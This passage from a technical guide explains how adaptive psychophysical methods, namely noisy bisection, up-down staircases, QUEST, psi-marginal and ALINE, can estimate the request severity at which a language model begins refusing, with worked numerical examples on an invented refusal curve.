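Each reply therefore gives at most 0.531 bits, so the search needs at least 4/0.531, or about 7.5, queries. Being confident of the result takes more queries. For a 5% risk of a wrong result, the method of Dereniowski and colleagues is guaranteed to need no more than 21.3 queries on average here.

The standard algorithm is probabilistic bisection, which Jedynak, Frazier and Sznitman (2012), in *Twenty Questions with Noise*, trace to Horstein (his paper dates from 1963). It gives every possible location a weight and never reduces a weight to zero. Frazier, Henderson and Waeber (2016), in *Probabilistic Bisection Converges Almost as Quickly as Stochastic Approximation*, set out the steps:

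1. Query the median, the point with half of the total weight on each side.
2. If replies are correct with probability p, multiply the weights on the side that the reply favours by 2p, and the weights on the other side by 2(1 − p).
3. Repeat from the new median.

With p = 0.9, the factors are 1.8 and 0.2. In 1974, Burnashev and Zigangirov adapted the method to a finite number of cells, which suits a ladder. The median rarely falls exactly on a rung, so the evaluator queries the nearest rung and rescales the weights to add up to 1.

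Given the replies that misled plain bisection (a refusal on rung 8, then answers on rungs 4, 6 and 7), probabilistic bisection sends the same four queries. Afterwards the gap between rungs 7 and 8 has 49% of the weight, but the gaps above rung 8 still have a total of 44%. The median is closest to rung 8, where the error happened, so the fifth query tests that rung again. If the model answers this time, the weight above rung 8 rises to 88%.

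On real refusal curves, replies become less reliable toward the threshold, so the assumption of constant error fails. An algorithm that assumes a 10% error rate everywhere treats a nearly random reply from rung 9 as strong evidence, and its confidence in the result soon becomes far too high. *Collaborative 20 Questions for Target Localization* (2013) uses the term "unbounded noise" for the difficult case where the error probability approaches one half as the query approaches the target.

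Frazier and colleagues deal with this by repeating each query until the replies are decisive. The evaluator keeps a running count of answers minus refusals on one rung. After m replies, the count is decisive once its size reaches

√(2m(ln(m + 1) − ln γ))

The chance of a wrong verdict is then at most γ/2. For a 10% error rate (γ = 0.2), the expected count on the invented ladder reaches this bound after about 11 replies on rung 12, 31 on rung 8 and 740 on rung 9. The weights are reliable, but the method can use nearly all its replies on one rung that hardly matters.

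Karp and Kleinberg's 2007 version changes the goal instead. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (Gretta and Price, 2023) describes this version, in which each rung has its own unknown probability and these probabilities never fall from one rung to the next. The search may return any gap where the curve comes within a margin ε of the target probability. On the invented ladder, with a target of 50% and ε = 0.1, the gaps between 8 and 9 and between 9 and 10 are both acceptable, and plain bisection succeeds in 49% of runs.

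The guarantee has to cover every rising curve, including very flat ones, so it requires many queries. If the model refused 40% of the time on every rung below the switch and 60% above it, each reply would supply only 0.029 bits, and finding the switch among 16 gaps would take about 138 queries. Gretta and Price found that Karp and Kleinberg's two algorithms perform worse than simple repetition at any realistic number of rungs. Gretta and Price's own algorithm does better than repetition only above about 1,000 rungs. An evaluator with 16 rungs gains little from this theory beyond the idea of keeping weights.

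### The simple staircase

In a staircase, the evaluator starts somewhere on the ladder, then moves up one rung after each answer and down one rung after each refusal, without keeping any weights. The staircase corrects its errors because a misleading reply shifts the position by only one rung, and later replies tend to shift it back.

The 50% target follows from this rule. On a rung with refusal probability P, the average move is

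(1 − P)·(+1) + P·(−1) = 1 − 2P

This is positive when P is below one half and negative when P is above it, so the staircase drifts toward the 50% point from either side.

Oron (2007), in *Up-and-Down and the Percentile-Finding Problem*, treats the sequence of rungs as a Markov chain, which also shows how tightly the trials cluster. Over a long run, the staircase must move up from rung u to rung u + 1 as often as it moves back down. If s_u is the share of trials spent on rung u, then

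s_u · (1 − P_u) = s_{u+1} · P_{u+1}

Working through the invented ladder with this equation gives:

| Rung | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of trials | 4% | 18% | 34% | 29% | 11% | 2% |

More than 99% of the trials fall on these six rungs, and the average rung is 9.3, the true threshold.

Here is a run of 20 trials from rung 6. The random numbers are successive pairs of digits of π after the decimal point (14, 15, 92 and so on). The model refuses when the pair, read as a percentage, is below the refusal probability. A stands for an answer and R for a refusal.

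| Trial | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rung | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 9 |
| Reply | A | A | A | A | R | A | A | R | R | A |

| Trial | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rung | 10 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| Reply | R | A | R | R | A | A | R | A | R | A |

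A reversal is a trial where the staircase changes direction. The first comes at trial 5, on rung 10, where the climb ends. The run has 12 reversals, on rungs 10, 9, 11, 9, 10, 9, 10, 8, 10, 9, 10 and 9, which average 9.5. The model's unlikely answer to rung 10 at trial 7 had no lasting effect, because the staircase returned to rung 10 two trials later.

The traditional way to estimate a threshold from a staircase is to average the reversals. Levitt (1971), in *Transformed Up-Down Methods in Psychoacoustics*, recommends this method for its simplicity and reports simulations in which it beat maximum-likelihood fitting in experiments of fewer than 30 trials. He advises using an even number of runs (stretches in one direction) to balance peaks and valleys. Oron argues that the method became established because of favourable simulations and is generally inferior, partly because it discards the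 trials between reversals. An evaluator can instead average every rung from the first reversal on. In this example, that also gives 9.5, as does an isotonic fit to the refusal rates with a straight line between rungs.

### Staircases for other refusal levels

Sometimes an evaluator needs to find a point other than the 50% point. A company whose software depends on a model, for example, may care more about where refusals start to become common. Levitt's transformed staircases target other points by requiring a sequence of replies before moving.

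Suppose the evaluator raises severity only after two answers in a row on the same rung, and lowers it after any refusal. The probability of two answers is (1 − P)². The staircase balances where an upward move and a downward move are equally likely:

(1 − P)² = 1/2, so P = 1 − √(1/2) = 29.3%

The mirror-image rule lowers severity only after two refusals in a row and raises it after any answer. It balances where P² = 1/2, so P = 70.7%. On the invented curve, the two rules balance at severities 8.4 and 10.2.

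Longer sequences set targets further from 50%, but the staircase moves more slowly. Requiring three answers in a row gives a target refusal rate of 20.6%, and requiring six gives 10.9%. Brown (1996), in *Additional rules for the transformed up-down method in psychophysics*, calculates that a staircase at its target needs an average of 1.7 trials per move with the two-in-a-row rule, 2.4 with three and 4.6 with six. Brown also gives rules for targets about five percentage points apart, and some of these rules need patterns of up to five replies.

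Kaernbach (1991), in *Simple adaptive testing with the weighted up-down method*, criticises the transformed rules for wasting replies. If a rule requires three answers in a row, two answers and a refusal lead to the same move as an immediate refusal. His alternative moves after every reply, but by different distances in the two directions. Let U be the upward step after an answer and D the downward step after a refusal. The average move is zero when

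(1 − P) · U = P · D, so U/D = P/(1 − P)

For a 25% target, the ratio is 1/3, so the evaluator goes up one rung after each answer and down three after each refusal. For a 75% target, the evaluator goes up three rungs after each answer and down one after each refusal. In Kaernbach's simulations of a two-choice task, the weighted rule produced about 5% less error than the two-in-a-row rule, or needed about 10% fewer trials for the same precision. It also worked better when the step size was badly chosen.

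That advantage may not carry over to a coarse ladder. On the invented ladder, the weighted one-up, three-down rule produces refusals on 25% of trials in the long run, but its average rung is 7.6, while the refusal curve crosses 25% at 8.2. The three-rung drops scatter the trials over a curved part of the refusal curve, where the average rung differs from the rung with the average refusal rate. The two-answer rule has a much smaller error, with an average of 8.3 against a target of 8.4. The weighted rule needs finer steps, or a fitted curve in place of the average.

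### Where to start, how far to step and when to stop

A staircase with one-rung steps takes about eight trials to climb from rung 1 to the threshold on the invented ladder. We learn little from those trials except that the model answers mild requests, and in a short run they bias the estimate toward the starting point.

*Psychophysical measurements in children* shows how large this effect can be. Its simulations used an observer with a true threshold of 10 and started each staircase at 30, with small steps. The average estimate was 16.8 after 10 reversals, 14.1 after 20 and still 10.6 after 100. Doubling the step size reduced the 20-reversal average to 12.0, though individual estimates varied slightly more. Lapses, simulated as random guesses on 5% of trials, raised the 20-reversal average from 14.1 to 15.3. Since the bias depends on the number of reversals, an evaluator can compare two models'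 thresholds only if both were measured with the same stopping rule.

A short preliminary search reduces the problem. *Estimation of Olfactory Sensitivity Using a Bayesian Adaptive Method* describes a standard smell test with 16 levels. The tester begins at or next to the weakest odour and moves two levels at a time until the person identifies the same level correctly twice. The staircase itself then begins, moving one level at a time. The evaluator of a language model could likewise start at the mild end and move up two rungs at a time until the model refuses the same rung twice.

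*A Sequential Design for Extreme Quantile Estimation Under Binary Sampling* gives 0.5 to 2 standard deviations of the distribution behind the curve as the working range for a simple staircase's step. A logistic curve with slope 1 has a standard deviation of 1.8 rungs, so the step can be about 0.9 to 3.6 rungs, and one rung is near the lower limit. With a slope of 4, the range is 0.2 to 0.9 rungs, so a one-rung step is slightly too large. If the curve is steeper still, the staircase alternates between the rungs on either side of the switch and gives an estimate of 9.5 for any threshold well inside that gap. Locating the threshold more precisely would require new requests between those two rungs.

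Levitt recommends continuing until there are at least six or eight reversals. In the 20-trial example, stopping after six reversals takes 12 trials and gives an estimate of 9.7, and stopping after eight takes 15 trials and gives 9.5. According to *PSYCHOACOUSTICS*, experimenters usually discard the first reversal or the first few, particularly when they came from large steps. Practice differs widely between fields. Oron reports that many anaesthesiologists stop at the fourth reversal, after roughly a dozen trials, whereas the method's inventors recommended about 40 trials. A fixed number of trials is easier to plan for and gives every model the same number of queries.

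### Steps that shrink

The evaluator can also start with large steps and make them smaller, which combines a fast approach with fine adjustment near the threshold. Robbins and Monro introduced the basic method, stochastic approximation, in 1951. If R is 1 for a refusal and 0 for an answer, and τ is the target refusal probability, the next severity is

x_{n+1} = x_n + (a/n)(τ − R_n)

For τ = 0.5, the steps up and down are equal and shrink as 1/n. For τ = 0.25, an answer raises severity by 0.25a/n and a refusal lowers it by 0.75a/n, so the steps keep Kaernbach's ratio of 1 to 3 as they shrink.

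The best value of a is 1 divided by the steepness of the curve at the target. The invented curve rises by 0.25 per rung at its 50% point, so a = 4 and the steps are 2, 1, 0.67, 0.5 rungs and so on. Levitt warns that starting with a step half the best size loses almost all of the efficiency, because the steps become too small before the search reaches the target. Starting with a step twice the best size loses only about 25%.

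A bad starting point causes the same trouble, because these steps would need 35 answers in a row to get from rung 1 to 9.3. In 1958 the mathematician Harry Kesten proposed shrinking the step only when the direction changes. The search then keeps taking two-rung steps through the mild requests and passes rung 9 within five trials.

Neither method fits a fixed ladder perfectly, because each can call for a request between two rungs, such as half a rung above rung 9, which someone would have to write. Oron leaves stochastic approximation out of his study for this reason. Levitt's practical substitute is to halve the step after the first, third and seventh runs, and so on. He reports that a single halving after the third run works almost as well when the experimenter already has a fair idea of the threshold and slope.

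On 16 rungs, a staircase could start at rung 8 with four-rung steps, then shorten them to two rungs at the first reversal and one at the second. Its opening queries are the same as in bisection, but it can recover from an early mistake. If the model gives a misleading refusal on rung 8 and then answers on rungs 4 and 6, the staircase returns to rung 8 for its fourth query, while bisection would go to rung 7.

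### Running several staircases together

Levitt recommends interleaving two or more staircases and choosing at random which one supplies the next trial. This keeps human subjects from working out the rule and anticipating the next stimulus. A model in a fresh conversation cannot anticipate the next trial, but interleaving is still useful. If one staircase starts at the mild end and the other at the severe end, the evaluator can see whether they meet. If they settle at different severities, either the runs are too short or refusal does not rise steadily with severity.

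Interleaving can also reveal dependence between trials. Levitt describes a test in which every trial of one staircase follows a positive response and every trial of the other follows a negative one. The difference between the two thresholds measures the dependence in units of the stimulus, and was about 1 decibel for one listener. In a single long conversation, the same design would measure carryover in rungs.

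A third use is to estimate the slope. One staircase aims at 29.3% refusal and the other at 70.7%. On a logistic curve with slope k, these points are 1.76/k rungs apart, so a gap of 1.76 rungs means a slope of 1 and a gap of 0.44 rungs means a slope of 4. The estimate is imprecise. Levitt measured the spread of five listeners' curves this way, averaging 60 trials per test. The standard deviation between repeated tests was about 6.3 microseconds, nearly half the average spread of 13.9 microseconds. Using the 15.9% and 84.1% points instead cut the error variance by about 30% for the same number of trials.

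Interleaving also saves time. Each query in a staircase depends on the previous reply, so a single staircase must send its queries one at a time. An evaluator with 50 ladders can run 50 staircases in parallel and keep the server busy.

### Slope, uncertainty and the ends of the ladder

A single staircase reveals almost nothing about the slope because it collects so few replies away from its target. In the 20-trial run, the model refused rung 9 once in eight trials and rung 10 six times in seven. These rates, 12% and 86%, make the switch look nearly abrupt, but the true probabilities are 43% and 67%. Estimates far from the target are even worse. *A Sequential Design for Extreme Quantile Estimation* reports simulations of 100-trial staircases estimating a one-in-a-thousand point, where the relative error was about 40% in one model even with well-chosen settings. A staircase aimed at 50% is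 therefore poorly suited to measuring how often a model answers the most severe requests.

The usual formula for the standard error also overstates the precision of the average. Once a staircase on the invented ladder has settled, the rungs it visits have a standard deviation of 1.12, and the formula gives a standard error of 0.25 rungs for 20 independent values. But each rung is next to the previous one, so the values are far from independent, and accounting for this doubles the standard error to 0.50. That correction depends on the slope, which the staircase has not measured. Repeating the whole staircase several times and using the spread of the results avoids the problem, but it takes several times as many replies. Oron warns more generally that failed experiments are "far from unlikely" with at most a few dozen yes-or-no replies.

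A short ladder biases the estimate when the threshold is near one end. If the model answers rung 16, the top rung, the evaluator has to repeat it. If the true threshold is 15.5, the long-run average is 15.1, because the staircase can move far below the threshold but not far above it. If the threshold is 17, beyond the top of the ladder, the average is 15.7, which looks like an ordinary result.

The smell test has a similar weakness. *Olfactory Thresholds of the U.S. Population of Home-Dwelling Older Adults* simulated the 16-level staircase, scored as usual by averaging the last four reversals. The staircase's reliability was only 0.41, where 1 means that score differences reflect only real differences between people. A simpler six-level test did better, and the staircase was also more biased for people whose thresholds lay at the strong-odour end.

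An evaluator can tell from the raw replies when a model's threshold lies above the top rung. A model with a threshold of 17 refuses rung 16 only 27% of the time, and about three quarters of the staircase's trials fall on that rung. The evaluator should then report the threshold as "above rung 16", or write more severe requests and continue, if the study can safely include them.

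## How do Bayesian methods choose the next request and state their uncertainty?

A Bayesian method assigns a probability to every possible threshold and updates these probabilities after each reply. It uses them to choose the next request and, at the end, to state how uncertain the result is. A staircase produces an average but no sound measure of its error.

The cycle starts with a prior, which gives each possible threshold a probability before any replies come in. The evaluator chooses a request, sends it and labels the reply. For each possible threshold, the refusal curve gives the probability of that reply, called the likelihood. Bayes' rule combines the two into a posterior:

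posterior(t) = prior(t) · P(reply | t) / P(reply)

P(reply) is the numerator summed over all possible thresholds, so the posterior adds up to 1. The posterior becomes the prior for the next trial, and the cycle repeats until a stopping rule is met. Probabilistic bisection follows the same cycle but assumes that replies are equally reliable on every rung. If the refusal curve is the likelihood instead, a reply changes the posterior most on rungs where the likely reply depends on the threshold.

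### One update by hand

Suppose the threshold is 6, 9 or 12, each equally likely, and the curve is logistic with slope 1 and no lapses. The evaluator sends the request at rung 9 and the model refuses.

| Threshold | Prior | Chance of refusing rung 9 | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.333 | 0.953 | 0.318 | 0.635 |
| 9 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| 12 | 0.333 | 0.047 | 0.016 | 0.032 |

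The products add up to 0.5, so dividing each by 0.5 gives the posterior. The refusal nearly rules out a threshold of 12. The probability of a threshold of 9 doesn't change, because a model with that threshold would refuse rung 9 half the time, the same rate the evaluator expected overall.

To choose the next request, the evaluator needs a measure of uncertainty. The usual one is entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, which is 0 bits when one threshold is certain. It was 1.58 bits before the refusal and is 1.10 bits after it. For each candidate request, the evaluator computes the posterior that each possible reply would produce, takes the entropy of each, and averages them according to how likely the replies are:

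| Next request | Chance of refusal | Entropy if refused | Entropy if answered | Expected entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rung 8 | 65% | 0.59 | 1.15 | 0.79 |
| Rung 11 | 93% | 0.97 | 1.23 | 0.99 |

Rung 8 is the better choice. An answer there would leave the evaluator slightly more uncertain, but a refusal is more likely and would nearly halve the entropy. A request at rung 11 would probably be refused, which the evaluator already expects. Repeating rung 9 would give 0.85 bits, and no rung gives more than rung 8.

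### QUEST

Watson and Pelli introduced the best-known Bayesian method, QUEST, in 1983. It fixes the slope and lapse rates in advance and estimates only the threshold. QUEST places each trial at the mode of the posterior, which is the most probable threshold.

In the example, the mode is 6, and a request on rung 6 has an expected entropy of 0.91 bits, clearly worse than rung 8. In *Efficient and Unbiased Modifications of the QUEST Threshold Method*, King-Smith and colleagues (1994) compared the mode with three alternatives by calculating every possible sequence of up to 20 replies. The median gave more precise estimates than the mode, and the mean, used in the version they named ZEST, did better still. Choosing the request with the lowest expected variance was slightly better than ZEST but took more computation. The mean also does better than the mode in the example. It is 7.2, so ZEST would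 send a request on rung 7, which has an expected entropy of 0.81 bits.

King-Smith and colleagues list three assumptions behind QUEST: the curve has the same shape under all conditions, the threshold stays constant during the test, and the trials are independent. All three are doubtful for language models. Slopes probably differ between models and subjects, providers can update a model during a study, and replies within one conversation affect each other. Starting a new conversation for each trial solves the last problem only if repeated replies to the same request also vary independently.

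An evaluator using QUEST has few settings to choose. For its smell test, *Estimation of Olfactory Sensitivity Using a Bayesian Adaptive Method* fixed the slope, set the lapse rate to 1%, and gave the threshold a normal prior so wide that it was practically flat. According to Psychtoolbox, a software collection for vision experiments, the original QUEST's final estimate is the mode of the posterior after dividing out the prior, so the prior helps choose the requests but doesn't shift the estimate.

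The range of possible thresholds can also extend past the ends of the ladder. Some of the contrast thresholds that King-Smith and colleagues collected were above 100%, which no screen can display. On a refusal ladder, this would let the posterior move above rung 16 when a model answers most of the severe requests. But the exact figure would depend heavily on the assumed slope and prior, so it is still safer to report "above rung 16".

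### The psi method

Kontsevich and Tyler's psi method, from 1999, treats the slope as unknown too. It keeps a probability for every combination of threshold and slope, and chooses requests by expected entropy, as in the example above:

1. Make a grid of thresholds and slopes and give each combination a prior probability.
2. For each request on the ladder, average the refusal curve over all combinations to get the chance of a refusal and of an answer.
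3. Work out the posterior that would follow each reply, and its entropy.
4. Average the entropies for each request, weighted by the chances from step 2.
5. Send the request with the lowest average.
6. Label the reply, keep the matching posterior, and return to step 2.
7. After the last trial, report the means of the threshold and the slope.

With 60 thresholds, 8 slopes and 16 requests, this requires calculating about 15,000 posterior values per trial, which is trivial for a computer. The method looks only one trial ahead, but *Comparison of methods for quick estimation of psychometric thresholds* (Chopin, Szinte and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which looking two trials ahead did no better.

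Learning the slope requires different requests from learning the threshold. Suppose the evaluator knows that the threshold is 9 but not whether the slope is 1 or 4. A request on rung 9 can't distinguish the two slopes, because the model would refuse it half the time with either one. On rung 10, the chance of refusal is 73% with a slope of 1 and 98% with a slope of 4. The psi method therefore chooses some requests away from the threshold, which a staircase aimed at 50% rarely does.

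### Parameters that only get in the way

Those extra requests are a poor use of the budget if the evaluator cares only about the threshold. But fixing the slope at a guess brings back QUEST's problem. Prins proposed the psi-marginal method in 2013 to get around this. Palamedes Toolbox's *Psi or Psi-marginal adaptive method*, the documentation for Prins's software, explains that each of the four curve parameters can be of primary interest, fixed, or a nuisance. The evaluator has to allow for a nuisance parameter but doesn't want to measure it.

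The method changes psi's algorithm only slightly, by summing the probabilities over all values of the nuisance parameters before computing the entropy in step 3. If the slope is a nuisance parameter, this leaves one probability per threshold, and the method minimises the entropy of those probabilities alone. It still chooses requests that give information about the slope, but only where this helps to locate the threshold.

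In computer simulations by Chopin and colleagues, psi-marginal estimated thresholds 1.6 times as precisely as psi did after 120 trials. The simulations copied a depth-vision test in which guessing is right half the time, so the size of the advantage may differ for refusals. Chopin and colleagues also combined psi-marginal with a grid that shrinks around the likely thresholds as replies come in. They recommend the combination when it is unclear what range contains the threshold, and plain psi-marginal otherwise because it is simpler to program.

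Watson's *QUEST+* (2017) extends the approach to any number of stimulus dimensions, curve parameters and possible replies. Allowing more than two replies is the most useful of these additions for refusals, because partial answers can then have their own category. Although the code is freely available, Paire and colleagues found fewer than ten published experiments that reported QUEST+ results by 2022, so most of the evidence for it comes from simulations. Computation also becomes a problem as the grid gains dimensions, and *Bayesian adaptive estimation of high-dimensional psychometric functions* puts the practical limit for QUEST+ at about four dimensions.

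### ALINE

All of these methods repeat the calculation from scratch on every trial. *ALINE* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a neural network in advance to choose the next query and estimate the parameters.

The network trains on simulated observers. In each round, the program draws an observer's true parameters from the prior and lets the network question that observer. One part of the network outputs an approximate posterior, and training raises the probability that this posterior gives to the true parameters. The other part chooses the queries, and its reward after each reply is the improvement in that probability:

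reward = log q(true parameters | replies so far) − log q(true parameters | replies before the last one)

Here q is the network's own approximate posterior. Queries are random during an initial warm-up period, because the reward means little until the estimates are reasonable. Training maximises the total reward over a whole run, so the network can learn to choose an uninformative query if it makes later ones more useful. Psi cannot do this, because it looks only one trial ahead.

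Huang and colleagues tested ALINE on simulated observers with four unknown parameters: threshold, slope, guess rate and lapse rate. Each run had 30 trials, with stimuli chosen from a set of 200. When the aim was to estimate the threshold and slope, ALINE did about as well as QUEST+ and psi-marginal. When the aim was to estimate the guess and lapse rates, ALINE and psi-marginal both had much smaller errors than QUEST+, which targeted all four parameters and used its trials mostly on the threshold and slope. ALINE chose stimuli near the threshold in the first case and at the extremes in the second. An evaluator who wants to know how often a model answers the most severe requests would likewise need many trials with those requests.

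ALINE took 0.002 seconds to choose a query, against 0.02 for psi-marginal and 0.07 for QUEST+, but this difference hardly matters when the language model takes several seconds to reply. ALINE needs many hours of training on a graphics processor and must be retrained for each new prior. Its training procedure also removes each stimulus from the set once the network has used it. This does little harm with 200 stimuli, but a 16-rung ladder needs repeats, so an evaluator would have to change that rule. For a single ladder, psi-marginal looks like the more practical choice.

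### Adapting the methods to refusals

The results so far come from perception experiments and simulations, and some features of refusals require changes to the statistical model. One such feature is judge error, which acts like a lapse rate, so the evaluator can include it in the likelihood. If the judge mislabels 5% of answers and 5% of refusals, the chance that it labels the response at rung 9 a refusal becomes 0.907, 0.500 and 0.093 for the three thresholds. A refusal label then gives posteriors of 0.605, 0.333 and 0.062, which is slightly weaker evidence than a refusal gave without judge error.

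The error rates are uncertain, but a check by a person can supply a prior for them. If a person reads 40 answers and finds that the judge called 2 of them refusals, a flat prior on the error rate becomes a beta distribution (a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability) with parameters 3 and 39 and a mean of 7.1%. The psi-marginal method can then treat the error rate as a nuisance parameter.

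Partial answers need two thresholds, t₁ for the switch from answers to partial answers and t₂ for the switch to full refusals. The expected entropy then averages over three possible replies instead of two. Suppose four pairs (t₁, t₂) are equally likely, the slope is 1, and the model gives a partial answer to rung 9:

| t₁, t₂ | Prior | Chance of a partial answer | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 9 | 25% | 0.453 | 25% |
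| 6, 12 | 25% | 0.905 | 50% |
| 9, 9 | 25% | 0 | 0% |
| 9, 12 | 25% | 0.453 | 25% |

One reply has moved the estimates of both thresholds, t₁ toward the mild end and t₂ toward the severe end. An evaluator who counted it as a refusal would have learned only about t₁.

Developers who test successive versions of a model can base the prior on earlier results. King-Smith and colleagues fitted their prior to 18,944 thresholds from their own laboratory. The distribution fell off much more slowly toward high thresholds than toward low ones. It left out the 3.87% of attempts in which the person never reported seeing anything, although these belong at the high end. Similarly, a prior for refusals built only from measurable thresholds would omit models that answer every request on the ladder.

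To save time, an evaluator can choose a batch of requests before seeing any of the replies. The calculation is the same, except that it averages over every combination of replies in the batch. In the three-threshold example, sending rung 9 twice at once leaves an expected 0.85 bits of uncertainty, while waiting for the first reply and then choosing rung 8 or rung 10 leaves 0.79. The batch gathers about 92% as much information in half the number of rounds. Larger batches should fall further behind one-at-a-time requests, because more of their requests go out before the evaluator knows roughly where the threshold is. It makes sense to spread the first batch over the ladder and concentrate later ones near the estimated threshold.

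### What a credible interval means

A 95% credible interval is a range that contains the threshold with 95% probability, given the replies, the prior and the assumed curve. Schütt, Harmeling and colleagues (2016), in *Painfree and accurate Bayesian estimation of psychometric functions for (potentially) overdispersed data*, remark that this is what most people think a confidence interval means. (A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals contain the true value in 95% of repeated experiments.)

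The Bayesian calculation works however the requests were chosen, so it can be applied to the 20-trial staircase run in the previous section. With a flat prior, the slope fixed at its true value of 1 and no lapses, the most probable threshold is 9.7, and the 95% interval runs from about 8.7 to 10.7, which includes the true threshold of 9.3. The interval is about two rungs wide, which fairly reflects how much 20 replies can show.

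If the evaluator wrongly fixes the slope at 4, the same replies give a threshold of 9.5 and an interval from 9.1 to 9.9. The estimate is slightly closer to the truth, by luck, but the interval is less than half as wide as it should be. The evaluator could not detect the error from these replies, because they happened to suggest a steep slope. When each slope is paired with its best threshold, the replies are about 17 times as probable under a slope of 4 as under the true slope. Letting the method estimate the slope would not have helped much, since the estimate would have been too steep. A prior based on longer tests of similar models would help more.

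If the slope must be fixed, it seems safer to assume a curve that is too shallow than one that is too steep. Chopin and colleagues found less bias in their simulations of ZEST when they assumed twice the average spread that earlier researchers had measured in people. *Fitting the psychometric function* warns that a wrong fixed slope or lapse rate can shift the threshold by an unknown amount.

A wrong slope can also end a test too early. *jsQUEST*, a version of QUEST for online experiments, gives two stopping rules from Watson and Pelli, which are to stop after a fixed number of trials or to stop when the interval is narrow enough. If the test stops when the posterior's standard deviation falls below 0.25 rungs, a slope of 1 and a flat prior require at least 64 replies, because each reply supplies at most 0.25 units of information. With the slope wrongly fixed at 4, the 20-trial run would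 already have stopped, since its standard deviation appears to be 0.20. Requiring a minimum number of trials gives some protection.

A narrow prior causes a different error. Suppose an earlier version of a model had a threshold of 9.3, and the evaluator gives the new version a normal prior centred on 9.3 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The new version's true threshold is 7.3, and 20 replies alone give an estimate of 7.3, also with a standard deviation of 0.5. The posterior mean is halfway between the two, at 8.3, and its interval of 7.6 to 9.0 excludes the true threshold. With a prior standard deviation of 2, the estimate would be 7.4.

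The evaluator can keep most of the benefit of past results by mixing two priors, for example 80% of the narrow one and 20% of a flat one over the 16 rungs. In this example, the flat prior's share rises from 20% to 60% after the 20 replies, so the interval again contains the true threshold. Dividing out the prior at the end, as the original QUEST does, would give an estimate of 7.3.

The assumption that refusal rises with severity can also be wrong. Chopin and colleagues simulated observers whose performance rose with the strength of the stimulus and then fell again. All six methods they tested failed badly when they assumed a curve that only rises. The median error was over 4,000%, so the estimates were typically more than 40 times the true value, and running 120 trials did not help. Adding a parameter for the fall solved most of the problem. With psi-marginal, the extra parameter did not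 make the estimates worse at 120 trials, even when the curve only rose. A model that starts answering again near the severe end of the ladder could cause equally large errors in a Bayesian method. For refusals, checking the ladder for this first is simpler than adding a parameter.

### One stray refusal

Setting the lapse rate to zero is a particularly risky shortcut, because it means that an unexpected reply can only be evidence about the threshold. Suppose thresholds 6, 9 and 12 are again equally likely, and the model refuses rung 1 because a filter reacts to a name in the request. The posteriors with and without a 3% lapse rate at the mild end are very different:

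| Threshold | Before | After, no lapse rate | After, 3% lapse rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 33.3% | 95.0% | 37.7% |
| 9 | 33.3% | 4.8% | 31.3% |
| 12 | 33.3% | 0.2% | 31.0% |
| Mean threshold | 9.0 | 6.2 | 8.8 |

Without a lapse rate, a refusal of rung 1 is very improbable under all three thresholds. But it is 20 times as probable under a threshold of 6 as under 9, so the method assigns almost all the probability to 6. QUEST would then test rung 6, where each answer multiplies the odds of 9 over 6 by only 1.9, so it would take five answers in a row to undo the mistake. With the lapse rate, the method attributes the refusal mostly to a lapse, and its estimate barely changes.

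A stray refusal distorts the estimate less once there are other replies. Adding a refusal of rung 2 to the 20-trial run moves the most probable threshold from 9.7 to 9.4 without a lapse rate, and by less than 0.01 rungs with one. The method can still find a very low threshold when it includes a lapse rate. Even after allowing for 3% lapses, a model with a threshold of 1 is 17 times as likely to refuse rung 1 as a model with a threshold of 9, so two or three refusals of rung 1 would be strong evidence of a low threshold.

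The evaluator still has to choose the lapse rate. *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds (d′)* assumes that people lapse on 2% of trials and then say "yes" or "no" equally often, which puts the top of the curve at 99%. Chopin and colleagues fixed the rate at 1.75% and cite earlier work that found no bias as long as the true rate was within one percentage point of the assumed one. With language models, the true rate is rarely known that well. For the final fit, estimating the rate from the replies is usually better, and *Enhancing simulations with intra-subject variability for improved psychophysical assessments* says this reduces the bias from isolated lapses.

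Schütt and colleagues give each free lapse rate a prior that is highest at zero and has a mean of 9%. They compared their software, psignifit 4, with an older version on hundreds of real datasets from vision experiments. The two versions differed by more than 20% on 63 datasets. In 45 of these, the lapse rate was well above the old version's limit of 5%, so the old version had fitted a curve that was too shallow. A refusal study could easily exceed that limit, since Jordan's judges mislabelled far more than 5% of answers.

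### When replies vary too much or too little

The likelihood treats each reply as an independent draw, with the probability the curve gives for that rung. If a model always gives the same reply to one wording, the calculation still counts every repeat as new evidence. In the first example, the probability that the threshold is 6 was 64% after one refusal of rung 9. Counting five identical refusals separately would make it 96%.

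Differences between wordings cause a similar problem, because they make refusal rates vary more than the likelihood allows. Intervals that ignore this excess variation, called overdispersion, are too narrow, and collecting more replies to the same wordings makes the problem worse.

Schütt and colleagues' remedy is the beta-binomial model. It divides the replies into blocks, which for refusals could be all the replies to one wording on one rung. Each block draws its own refusal probability from a beta distribution whose mean is P, the value on the curve, and whose variance is η²P(1 − P). The new parameter η runs from 0 (no extra variation) to 1 (every reply in a block is the same). The refusal rate observed over N replies in a block then has variance

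P(1 − P) · [η² + (1 − η²)/N]

This variance is 1 + (N − 1)η² times the usual binomial variance. With η = 0.2 and N = 25 replies per block, it is 1.96 times as large, so a standard error calculated without η is too small and should be multiplied by 1.4. With the same η and P = 50%, the standard error for one block cannot fall below 10 percentage points, however many replies the evaluator collects.

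η is 0.6 in the earlier example, where a model refused half of all wordings 20% of the time and the other half 80% of the time. In the vision data that Schütt and colleagues examined, few datasets had an η of around 0.2 and none exceeded 0.35. Refusals could therefore be more overdispersed than most human data if wording matters as much as it does in the earlier example. When every block contains a single reply, the factor is 1 and the ordinary model is correct, which is another reason to use a new wording for each trial.

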